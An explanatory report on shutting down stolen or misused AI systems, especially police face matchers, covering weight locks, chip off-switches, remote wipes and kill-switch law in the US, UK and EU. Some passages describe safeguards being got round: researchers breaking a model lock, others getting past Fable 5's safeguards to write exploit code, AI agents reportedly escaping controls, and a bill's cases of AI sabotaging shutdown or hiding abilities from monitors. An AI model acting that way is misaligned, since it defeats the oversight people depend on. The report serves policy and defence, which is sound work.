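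Expiry doesn't help once a thief has the key. If he has copied the encrypted file and extracts the key during the one day it is valid, he can decrypt the file and keep the decrypted copy permanently. The chip erases its key because the approved program instructs it to, and the thief's computer doesn't run that program.

The protected area on a small device is often too small for a whole model, so designers put some layers inside and leave the rest exposed. Oesch and colleagues cite research on TEESlice, which found that an attacker can exploit the public model the owner started from. A police force that had adapted a free face-recognition model would be vulnerable to this, so it should protect the layers that contain secret information rather than those that are easiest to protect.

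*LoREnc* (2026) encrypts part of the weights on a user's device, but assumes that the keys stay safe. *Tessera* (2026) protects weights as they load onto small devices, but someone who can write to the device's memory could corrupt them without being detected.

Even with these flaws, locking the weights would stop most gangs that break in over a network, because few of them have the skills to extract a chip's secrets. But the lock has to be in place at the supplier and at every other customer before the theft, because it can't disable a readable copy that has already leaked.

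### Models that work badly in the wrong hands

A lock can also be part of the weights, so that a stolen copy runs but gives poor answers without a secret key. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) locks a trained image model by directly changing its weights so that it works properly only if the user adds a secret trigger to each picture. A police server could add the trigger automatically, but a thief who stole the server's code along with the weights might find it.

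Researchers have already defeated one such lock, HPNN, which dates from 2020 and ties a model to a key stored in the device. In 2024, You Li and colleagues recovered information about the key without reading it from the chip, using the locked weights, the model's structure and the scores the device returned to their queries.

Locks can also weaken when the owner trains the model further, because the training changes the locked weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes a solution called ADALOC, which uses a small part of the weights as the key, keeps those weights in protected memory, and limits further training to them. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) finds such locks much less developed than methods for proving who owns a stolen model.

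Other researchers assume that criminals will have the weights, so they try to make them hard to repurpose. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections could withstand. Removing the text did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

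This went better than Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills, probably because a model can learn much of hacking from ordinary code but can't deduce specialised biology from ordinary text. The method doesn't help with police models such as face matchers, because a gang would use the same ability the police need, so there is no separate harmful ability to leave out.

### Off-switches inside chips

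Petrie proposes building a deadman's switch into the chip itself, so that a thief couldn't delete it as they could a line of code. Every AI chip would have thousands of small circuits, called security blocks. Each block would control an essential operation, such as adding numbers or passing data along.

When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance. Every operation uses one unit, and the block stops working when none are left. An old licence can't be reused because it was signed for a different random number.

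A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

The large number of blocks makes tampering hard. Suppose an attacker can disable one block without damaging the chip 99% of the time, and has to disable 1,000 of them. His chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. This calculation treats each attempt as independent, which it would not be if the blocks shared a design flaw. A thief who stole the authoriser's signing key could also issue himself licences for every block. Petrie suggests using several block designs and requiring several organisations to sign together.

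Nobody has built the design. Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design and make, and longer still to replace the chips already in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a less severe proposal from RAND, which would cut a chip's performance to 1% of normal when its licence ran out.

Petrie aims to stop anyone from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. A gang with a stolen face-matching system needs only one ordinary graphics card, and shops have already sold millions of these without an off-switch. The design would be a bigger obstacle to someone who stole one of the largest language models and wanted to serve many customers.

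### What phone locks did to phone theft

The longest record of what happens when stolen devices stop working comes from phones. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which requires the owner's password before anyone can set up the phone again. Over the next 12 months, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York, 40% in San Francisco and 50% in London, according to MacRumors (2015).

Activation Lock may not have caused all of the fall in iPhone thefts. The Georgia Straight reports that in the first five months of 2014, general theft in New York fell by 10%, while iPhone thefts fell by 19%. Thefts of Samsung phones rose by over 40% in the same period, which suggests that thieves had switched to phones they could still sell. Results were weaker elsewhere. Police figures in 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* show iPhone thefts down by 17%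 in Austin and 11% in Oakland, but up by 32% in Seattle. Some older phones did not have the lock switched on, and thieves could sell locked phones for parts.

London's thieves also found buyers abroad. Tahir (2025) reports that about 80,000 phones were stolen in the city in a year. Of the 4,177 stolen iPhones covered in the Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*, 70% had Activation Lock on and 84% later connected to Apple's network, mostly overseas. So at least 54% had the lock on and still reconnected. This doesn't prove that thieves had beaten the lock, since a phone may connect without becoming fully usable, and the police were still working with Apple to understand the data.

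Apple has since changed its security system to make stolen phones harder to reuse. In June 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* reported that thefts and robberies involving phones had fallen by 18% in 12 months. The police had also made hundreds of arrests, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to Apple's change.

A similar lock would discourage someone from stealing an officer's tablet to resell it. It would do less to stop a thief who wants the weights, because he can take the tablet apart and try to read its memory. He can also keep it in a metal-lined bag to block a wipe command. The tablet could erase its key after a day without contact, but then it would also stop working for an officer who spent two days without a signal.

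### Cutting the power

Politicians sometimes talk of pulling the plug on a dangerous AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that American authorities could not do this quickly within the law.

The paper covers AI that has escaped its operator's control and explicitly excludes misuse by people. It treats cutting the power as the last of six steps because it is the most costly and least precise. The first five are monitoring the system, revoking its credentials or disconnecting it voluntarily, shutting down the model, shutting down the building, and forcing network companies to cut the connection. Each can fail. For example, an AI agent may hold credentials that nobody knows about, and the developer can't shut down copies on computers it doesn't control.

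Cutting the grid connection may not stop the computers. Backup power kept data centres running when they lost grid power in two recent events. Running a model also takes far fewer computers than training one, so a copy could be running in many more places, most of them smaller and harder to notice.

These physical obstacles also apply when criminals have the AI, and cutting the power makes even less sense against a stolen police model because it needs so little equipment. If the model is running on a laptop, the battery will keep it going, and police who have found the right house can take the laptop instead of cutting power to the street. If a gang has rented a server in a data centre, the operator can unplug that one machine. Unplugging the whole building would also cut off other customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives this as a reason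 not to house AI chips with other important computers.

### Four cases

The table assumes that the police find out about the theft and react promptly.

| Switch | Hijacked account | Stolen police device | Copied weights | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the hosted model | Works, but stops every officer | Stops only searches that use the server | No effect | Stops further queries |
| Revoking the account or key | Works | Cuts off the server | No effect | Stops further queries |
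| Expiring licence | No effect, because the system is licensed | Works when the licence runs out, unless he removes the check | Fails if he removes the check | No effect |
| Weights locked to chips | No effect | Stops him from moving the weights elsewhere | Works unless he breaks the lock or gets the key | No effect |
| Remote wipe | No effect on the intruder's own computer | Works if the device connects | No effect | No effect |
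| Cutting power | Stops every officer | No effect on a battery | Works only if police find the computer | Works only if police find the computer |

A hijacked account is the easiest threat to stop because administrators can revoke it. Before they do, they should check whether the intruder has used it to create other accounts. Revoking the account cannot take back the names and addresses the intruder has already seen.

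Police should revoke a stolen device's credentials quickly, even if they expect the wipe to fail, because the thief may be more interested in searching their database than in the device. If all devices share one password, cutting off the thief also cuts off every officer, so Oesch and colleagues recommend separate credentials for each device.

Locked weights are the only defence in the table that works against a copied file without the police having to find it. They don't work against a surrogate, because it was never part of the owner's system. The owner can only cut off the queries before the attacker has enough answers, and then change the original so that the surrogate no longer predicts its mistakes.

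### When the switch itself does the damage

On 11 March 2026, attackers wiped tens of thousands of employee devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company. They used no malware, according to *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026). KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that they appear to have sent a "remote wipe" command through Microsoft Intune, a service that companies use to manage staff devices. Some employees with work email on their personal phones reportedly lost the data on those phones too. Nearly a week later, Stryker's electronic ordering systems were still offline. Handala, a pro-Palestinian hacktivist group, claimed responsibility, so the motive was apparently political.

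A gang could use a police force's kill switch in the same way, for instance to wipe every number-plate camera on its escape route. WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident* reports that after the Stryker attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions. This makes the switch harder to abuse, but it also gives a thief more time to copy files before anyone can use it.

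An attacker may not need access to the kill switch to set it off. Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering, and Oesch and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately trigger this response to disable a satellite or a heart monitor. Similarly, if police cameras erased themselves when shaken, a gang could disable them by hitting them.

#### False alarms

An automatic switch reacts faster than a person, which matters when a small model can leave the network in minutes. Axios reports that OpenAI set out to build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. However, a mistake can also trigger an automatic switch.

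Suppose a police system checks itself for intruders every hour and shuts down if it detects one, and each check has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. With 8,760 checks a year, it will shut down by mistake about 0.9 times a year on average. If a serious intrusion happens once every five years, there will be more than four false shutdowns for each real one. A false shutdown could happen while officers are following a kidnapper's car, or during an operation like INTERPOL's five-day search for terrorism suspects.

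A force can reduce the damage by matching the response to the evidence. An odd login might justify suspending one account, and a large outgoing transfer might justify blocking all exports while searches continue. Stopping the whole system makes sense if someone may have tampered with the model, because officers could then be acting on false results.

#### Losing the connection or the keys

Expiring licences can also shut out their rightful users. If a licence lasts seven days, a thief may get up to seven days' use from a stolen chip, and an honest owner can keep working through a network failure of about the same length. A one-day licence limits the thief to a day at most, but a two-day network failure would then lock out the police too. Petrie suggests licences that last for days and can be renewed in an emergency by satellite link or hand-carried storage device.

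Losing the signing keys would be worse, because no chip could ever get another licence. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup could also be stolen, which is one reason to require several parties to sign.

The switch also gives power to whoever controls it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many countries would reject a system that lets one party disable their chips remotely. A police force has a similar problem on a smaller scale if a foreign supplier can turn off the force's face search during a contract dispute.

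#### Carrying on without the system

*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown that could disrupt their daily work. The plan matters more if someone else can order the shutdown, as they could under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress.

If face search were shut down, police might use an older version of the software, ask another force for help, or compare photographs by eye. The UK's Police National Database handles too many searches for people to take over for long, so police would have to decide in advance which cases come first. Number-plate cameras could keep recording while the central search is down, and officers could type in the most urgent plates.

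The backup version has to run on separate machines with separate administrator accounts. Otherwise an intruder who shuts down the main system can shut down the backup with the same login. It also needs regular tests with real users, because officers who first try it during an emergency may find that their passwords have expired.

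## What the law requires, and who may order a shutdown

A gang that copies a police force's face matcher breaks the law, and the force may have broken it too if it left the files on a badly protected server. Laws like these punish theft or make it harder, but they don't let a government order an AI system shut down. In 2026 politicians in Washington and London argued over whether to create that power. In June the US government showed that it could already take two of the most advanced models offline by sending a letter.

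### Punishing the thief

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access data on a computer without authority. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five if the intruder meant to commit another serious offence, such as blackmail. The law applies to an AI model's weights as it does to any other data, even if the intruder takes nothing. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits similar conduct.

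The American law works better against outsiders than against dishonest officers. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a number plate in a police database for about $5,000. In 2021 the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction under that law because his login entitled him to see the record, even though he looked at it for a forbidden reason. Prosecutors can still charge such officers under other laws, such as bribery laws. British courts are stricter and have convicted officers who looked up police records for private purposes.

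Trade secret law protects a model's weights. In the United States, stealing a trade secret is a federal crime, and a jury convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding of it. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the secret, so a company that leaves weights on an open server may lose this protection. English law has no general crime of stealing a trade secret. In 1978 a court ruled that a student who had obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because information isn't property. The National Security Act 2023 does make it a crime to take trade secrets for a foreign power. If a gang with no link to a foreign power takes the weights, the company can sue, but it is unlikely to recover any money.

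Both laws are harder to apply to model extraction. Someone who works out how a product behaves by using it lawfully has generally not stolen a trade secret. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if that person had opened accounts under false names or used someone else's login.

Computer crime laws can also apply to people who are trying to help. A researcher who tests whether a police supplier's server is open may commit the offence himself, whatever his motive. Four members of the House of Lords want the British government to review whether honest security researchers need a legal defence. They propose this in amendment 164 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, published in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026).

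### Making the owner secure the system

Data protection law requires police to guard personal data, but some models, such as number-plate readers, may contain none. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires security for the AI system itself if the Act classes it as high-risk.

The high-risk list includes many police systems. It covers software that identifies people at a distance by comparing them with a reference database, whether through live face recognition or searches of old footage. It also covers tools that judge how reliable a piece of evidence is, or how likely someone is to become a victim of crime. But a system isn't on the list just because police use it. The list doesn't mention number-plate readers, and a supplier could argue that it doesn't cover a program that only sorts suspected abuse images.

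Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change the systems' behaviour or performance. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered models, inputs designed to fool the system, and "confidentiality attacks". These should include attempts to extract training data, and perhaps also the theft of weights. But the article deals mainly with keeping the system working properly, and stealing a copy of a model doesn't stop the owner's model from working. The article doesn't prescribe specific defences such as encryption or confidential computing.

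Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it. The person in charge must be able to bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. For face recognition, at least two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though a country may exempt its police if it considers this requirement disproportionate.

Police who use a high-risk system must assign people with the right training and authority to oversee it. If the police have reason to think the system endangers people's safety or rights, they must suspend it and tell the supplier and the regulator. A force that found an intruder had altered its face matcher would almost certainly have to switch it off. If someone had only copied the weights, the duty would be less clear, because the original would still give correct answers.

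None of these rules for high-risk police systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives suppliers another 16 months to prepare, but during that time the Act doesn't require police face matchers to be secure. The wait could be longer for systems already in use, since the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

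The Act doesn't bind British police. It may still help them indirectly, because Cognitec, the German company that makes the UK's face matcher, will have to meet the rules if it sells to police in the EU. Britain's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* deals with essential services and their suppliers. Two peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, have asked, in an amendment, whether it should also regulate "an AI product or service".

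#### The largest models

Developers of the largest general models face separate security rules, and most of these already apply.

| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of size | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | More than 10²⁶ calculations, and revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's |
| Security | Adequate protection for the model and the equipment it runs on | Publish and follow a plan that covers securing unreleased weights | Publish and follow a safety plan |
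| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California's law requires a developer to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. The EU's code of practice is stricter, but voluntary. Developers who sign it to show that they comply with the Act promise to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. They also promise to defend their models against criminals and disloyal insiders.

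A police face matcher falls far below all these limits. By a rough estimate, training a good one takes 10²⁰ calculations, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The duties in the table therefore don't apply if a supplier's face matcher leaks.

### Powers that police already have

The law already lets police stop some stolen systems. With a warrant, they can seize a gang's laptop or rented server and any model on it. A court can also authorise companies to disrupt criminals' servers, as an American court did with the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. For a small police model, these ordinary powers are likely to matter more than any law written for AI, since they apply whatever the model cost to train. But police have to find the computer and persuade a judge, and they may need another country's help if the computer is abroad.

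Politicians who want a kill switch usually worry about a different danger, a powerful AI that its developer can no longer control or that attacks a country's power grid or hospitals faster than a court can respond.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the best-known American proposal on 23 July. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It has not become law.

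The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to have the technical means to

- stop a model from answering
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the whole system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. He would have to consider milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. He would also have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

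He could order a company to act only after a "covered incident", which means one of four things:

1. Somebody or something has sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system has done something its developer or operator did not intend, and has killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
3. The system has hidden an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms meant to monitor it or shut it down.
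4. The system has pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

Events during structured safety tests don't count. Before ordering a shutdown, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out as soon as practicable, warn its users where it could, and keep the model's weights and operating records so that investigators could study what had gone wrong.

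#### Appeals and fines

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. He would have five days to reply, and if he didn't, the request would count as denied. The company could therefore spend a week offline before getting an answer. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill doesn't say that the order would be suspended while the court considered the case.

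This makes sense if the danger is real, because suspending the order during an appeal would leave the system running. If the Secretary is mistaken, the delay harms the company and all its customers, and the bill offers them no compensation.

The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its AI, so the maximum fine for each day of defiance would equal roughly two weeks of that revenue. The Secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, and companies would have 30 days to correct trivial breaches.

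#### A stolen police model

The bill would do almost nothing about a stolen police face matcher. It covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million. Suppose a supplier rented 64 chips for a month to train a face matcher, at $3 an hour for each chip. That would cost

64 × 720 × $3 = $138,240

or about one seven-hundredth of the threshold. The bill also applies only to companies that offer a system to others over a network or in a similar way and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A police force doesn't earn anything from its face search.

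| Question | Police face matcher | Leading commercial language model |
|---|---|---|
| Did training take over $100 million in computing? | No | Possibly |
| Does its owner earn $500 million a year from it? | Very unlikely | Yes, at the biggest companies |
| Would theft by a person count as an incident? | No | No |
| Must its owner be able to suspend a suspicious account? | Not under this bill | Yes, if the bill covers it |

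The Secretary would update the definitions every year and could lower the thresholds. Even with lower thresholds, the list of incidents covers unauthorised access to weights only when the AI system itself obtains them, not when people steal them. If a gang stole the weights of a leading language model, the bill would not require the developer to report the theft, and the Secretary could not issue an order on that ground alone.

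A criminal might still trigger the power in other ways. The sabotage clause doesn't say who must commit the sabotage, so it could cover an intruder who stops a developer from shutting down a hijacked model. The clause on deaths and damage is less clear, because the bill requires only that "a developer or operator" did not intend the harm. If a gang uses a model to attack a hospital, the gang intends the harm but the developer doesn't. Lawyers could argue over whether a thief who runs a copy counts as its operator. Either way, the order would go to the developer, who can't switch off a copy on the thief's computer.

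The part of the bill most useful against ordinary crime would require a company to be able to suspend any account that it or the Secretary considered likely to break the law or the terms of service. Suspending the account would stop a gang that was using a stolen login to plan frauds with a large hosted model. Developers can generally do this already, as Anthropic did when it closed the accounts used for distillation, so the bill would mainly turn an existing practice into a duty. The bill gives the company a right to challenge an emergency order, but it gives customers no right to challenge a company that suspends their account by mistake.

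Congress also has rival proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law.

### The letter that took two models offline

In June, the US government used existing law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that use it to defend their computers. That Friday, the government ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's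 own foreign employees.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Its other models remained available. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

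The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it tried the same tasks on weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they also found the flaws and produced the code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the order removed a tool whose relevant abilities were already available in other models.

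| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The order arrives and Anthropic cuts off all users |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The controls lasted 18 days. To get them lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome an uneasy truce and says the risk of another shutdown could complicate the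 company's plans to sell shares to the public.

The order also hurt defenders, because the organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it for two weeks or more.

#### The legal basis

The government didn't publish the order or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for something that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China. Just Security said this type of letter wasn't new, but called this order's breadth unprecedented because it shut out every foreigner in the world.

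Export law can reach people inside the United States because it treats giving technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence, "including deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality. A developer that could do this might keep serving Americans under a similar order, but every user would have to hand over more personal information.

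The government's action can be defended. If it believed that hostile hackers could turn a very capable model against American networks, waiting for a hearing would have given them time to attack, and publishing the details might have shown them how. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but argues that it should do so through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. It also argues that a narrow flaw in the safeguards didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

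Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified. Export law also makes the decision hard to challenge, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual court review of government agencies.

### The argument in Britain

Computer Weekly reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with the backing of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs also supported the proposal.

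Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer system, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

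Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular drills. After a shutdown they could not reopen until they had reported what happened and taken steps to prevent a recurrence. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If he suspected an operator of breaking these rules, he could close its premises or turn off its systems, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

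This amendment covers criminals better than the American bill does. It applies whether the AI acted "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so a gang that used a model to attack hospitals could trigger it. It would not cover a gang searching stolen custody photographs on a laptop, because the gang isn't using a data centre and the harm, though it may be serious for a witness, isn't catastrophic in the amendment's sense.

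Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later put forward a similar proposal in the House of Lords. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that its supporters called it a "vital safety net". Their argument resembles the one for a fire alarm, which is worth installing even if it is never used. The equipment and drills also have to exist before an emergency, because a minister couldn't create them quickly enough once one had begun.

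The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the main reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still get it elsewhere or someone abroad developed another.

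The government is right about models that run abroad, which include most of the leading ones, and about copies that anyone can download. Its argument is weaker for an attack run from a British data centre. Shutting down the data centre would at least interrupt the attack and force the attackers to find other computers. The benefit depends on how quickly they could move, and a well-prepared gang might have a second server ready in another country.

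Some critics thought the peers' proposal too narrow, arguing that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The June order, for example, was made in Washington, and it led Anthropic to cut off its customers, including those in Britain, from Fable 5.

Sobel has introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of "superintelligent" AI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time and they usually lack government support.

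#### The power the government does want

The government opposed a kill switch but sought a different power in the same bill. Under amendments in the UK Parliament list of 4 September, a minister could order an organisation to stop using a British or foreign supplier's product, or to remove, disable or change it, if the product created a risk to national security. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate, and consult the organisation and the supplier where practicable, but could keep the order secret.

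This power applies to the customer, so it doesn't require control over the model. It could cover organisations that ministers consider essential to the economy or the country's daily life, once regulations name them. The amendments don't mention police, but if regulations included them, a minister could tell every force to disable a face matcher whose supplier had let a hostile state tamper with it.

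### Who decides, and on what grounds

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in Lawfare, that lawmakers want kill switches but have not settled who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. The American and British measures differ greatly on these questions.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | June directive | Sobel's amendment | UK supplier orders |
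|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Commerce Secretary, reportedly | A government minister | A government minister |
| What stops | A large hosted model, or some of its users | Foreigners' use of two models | A data centre or an AI system in it | A customer's use of a product |
| Grounds | A listed incident has happened | Not published | Reasonable belief in a catastrophic risk | A risk to national security |
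| Status | Not law | Withdrawn | Government opposes the idea | Proposed by the government |

In every case a politician decides first and a court gets involved later, if at all. Ministers can act faster than judges, but they are more open to political pressure. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. According to Bove, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nobody has shown that the dispute influenced the June order, but the suspicion is hard to disprove because the grounds for the order are secret.

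The grounds for a shutdown matter as much as who may order it. The American bill makes the Secretary wait until an incident has happened. This prevents him from acting on a vague fear, but for one kind of incident it could mean waiting until ten people have died. Sobel's amendment would let a minister act on a reasonable belief that a catastrophe was likely. That might save lives, but a false alarm might also close a data centre that holds hospital records.

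For an ordinary police system, the EU's AI Act is more practical than any of these. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a national regulator that finds a system dangerous to people's safety or rights can order its maker to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The regulator can do this before a catastrophe happens, even if the system cost less than $100 million.

In most break-ins, though, the police will have to decide. British law doesn't specify who in a force may turn off face search, so each force has to choose someone. Otherwise, the engineer who notices the intruder may spend the first hour looking for an officer senior enough to approve the shutdown. A thief can copy a small model in minutes.
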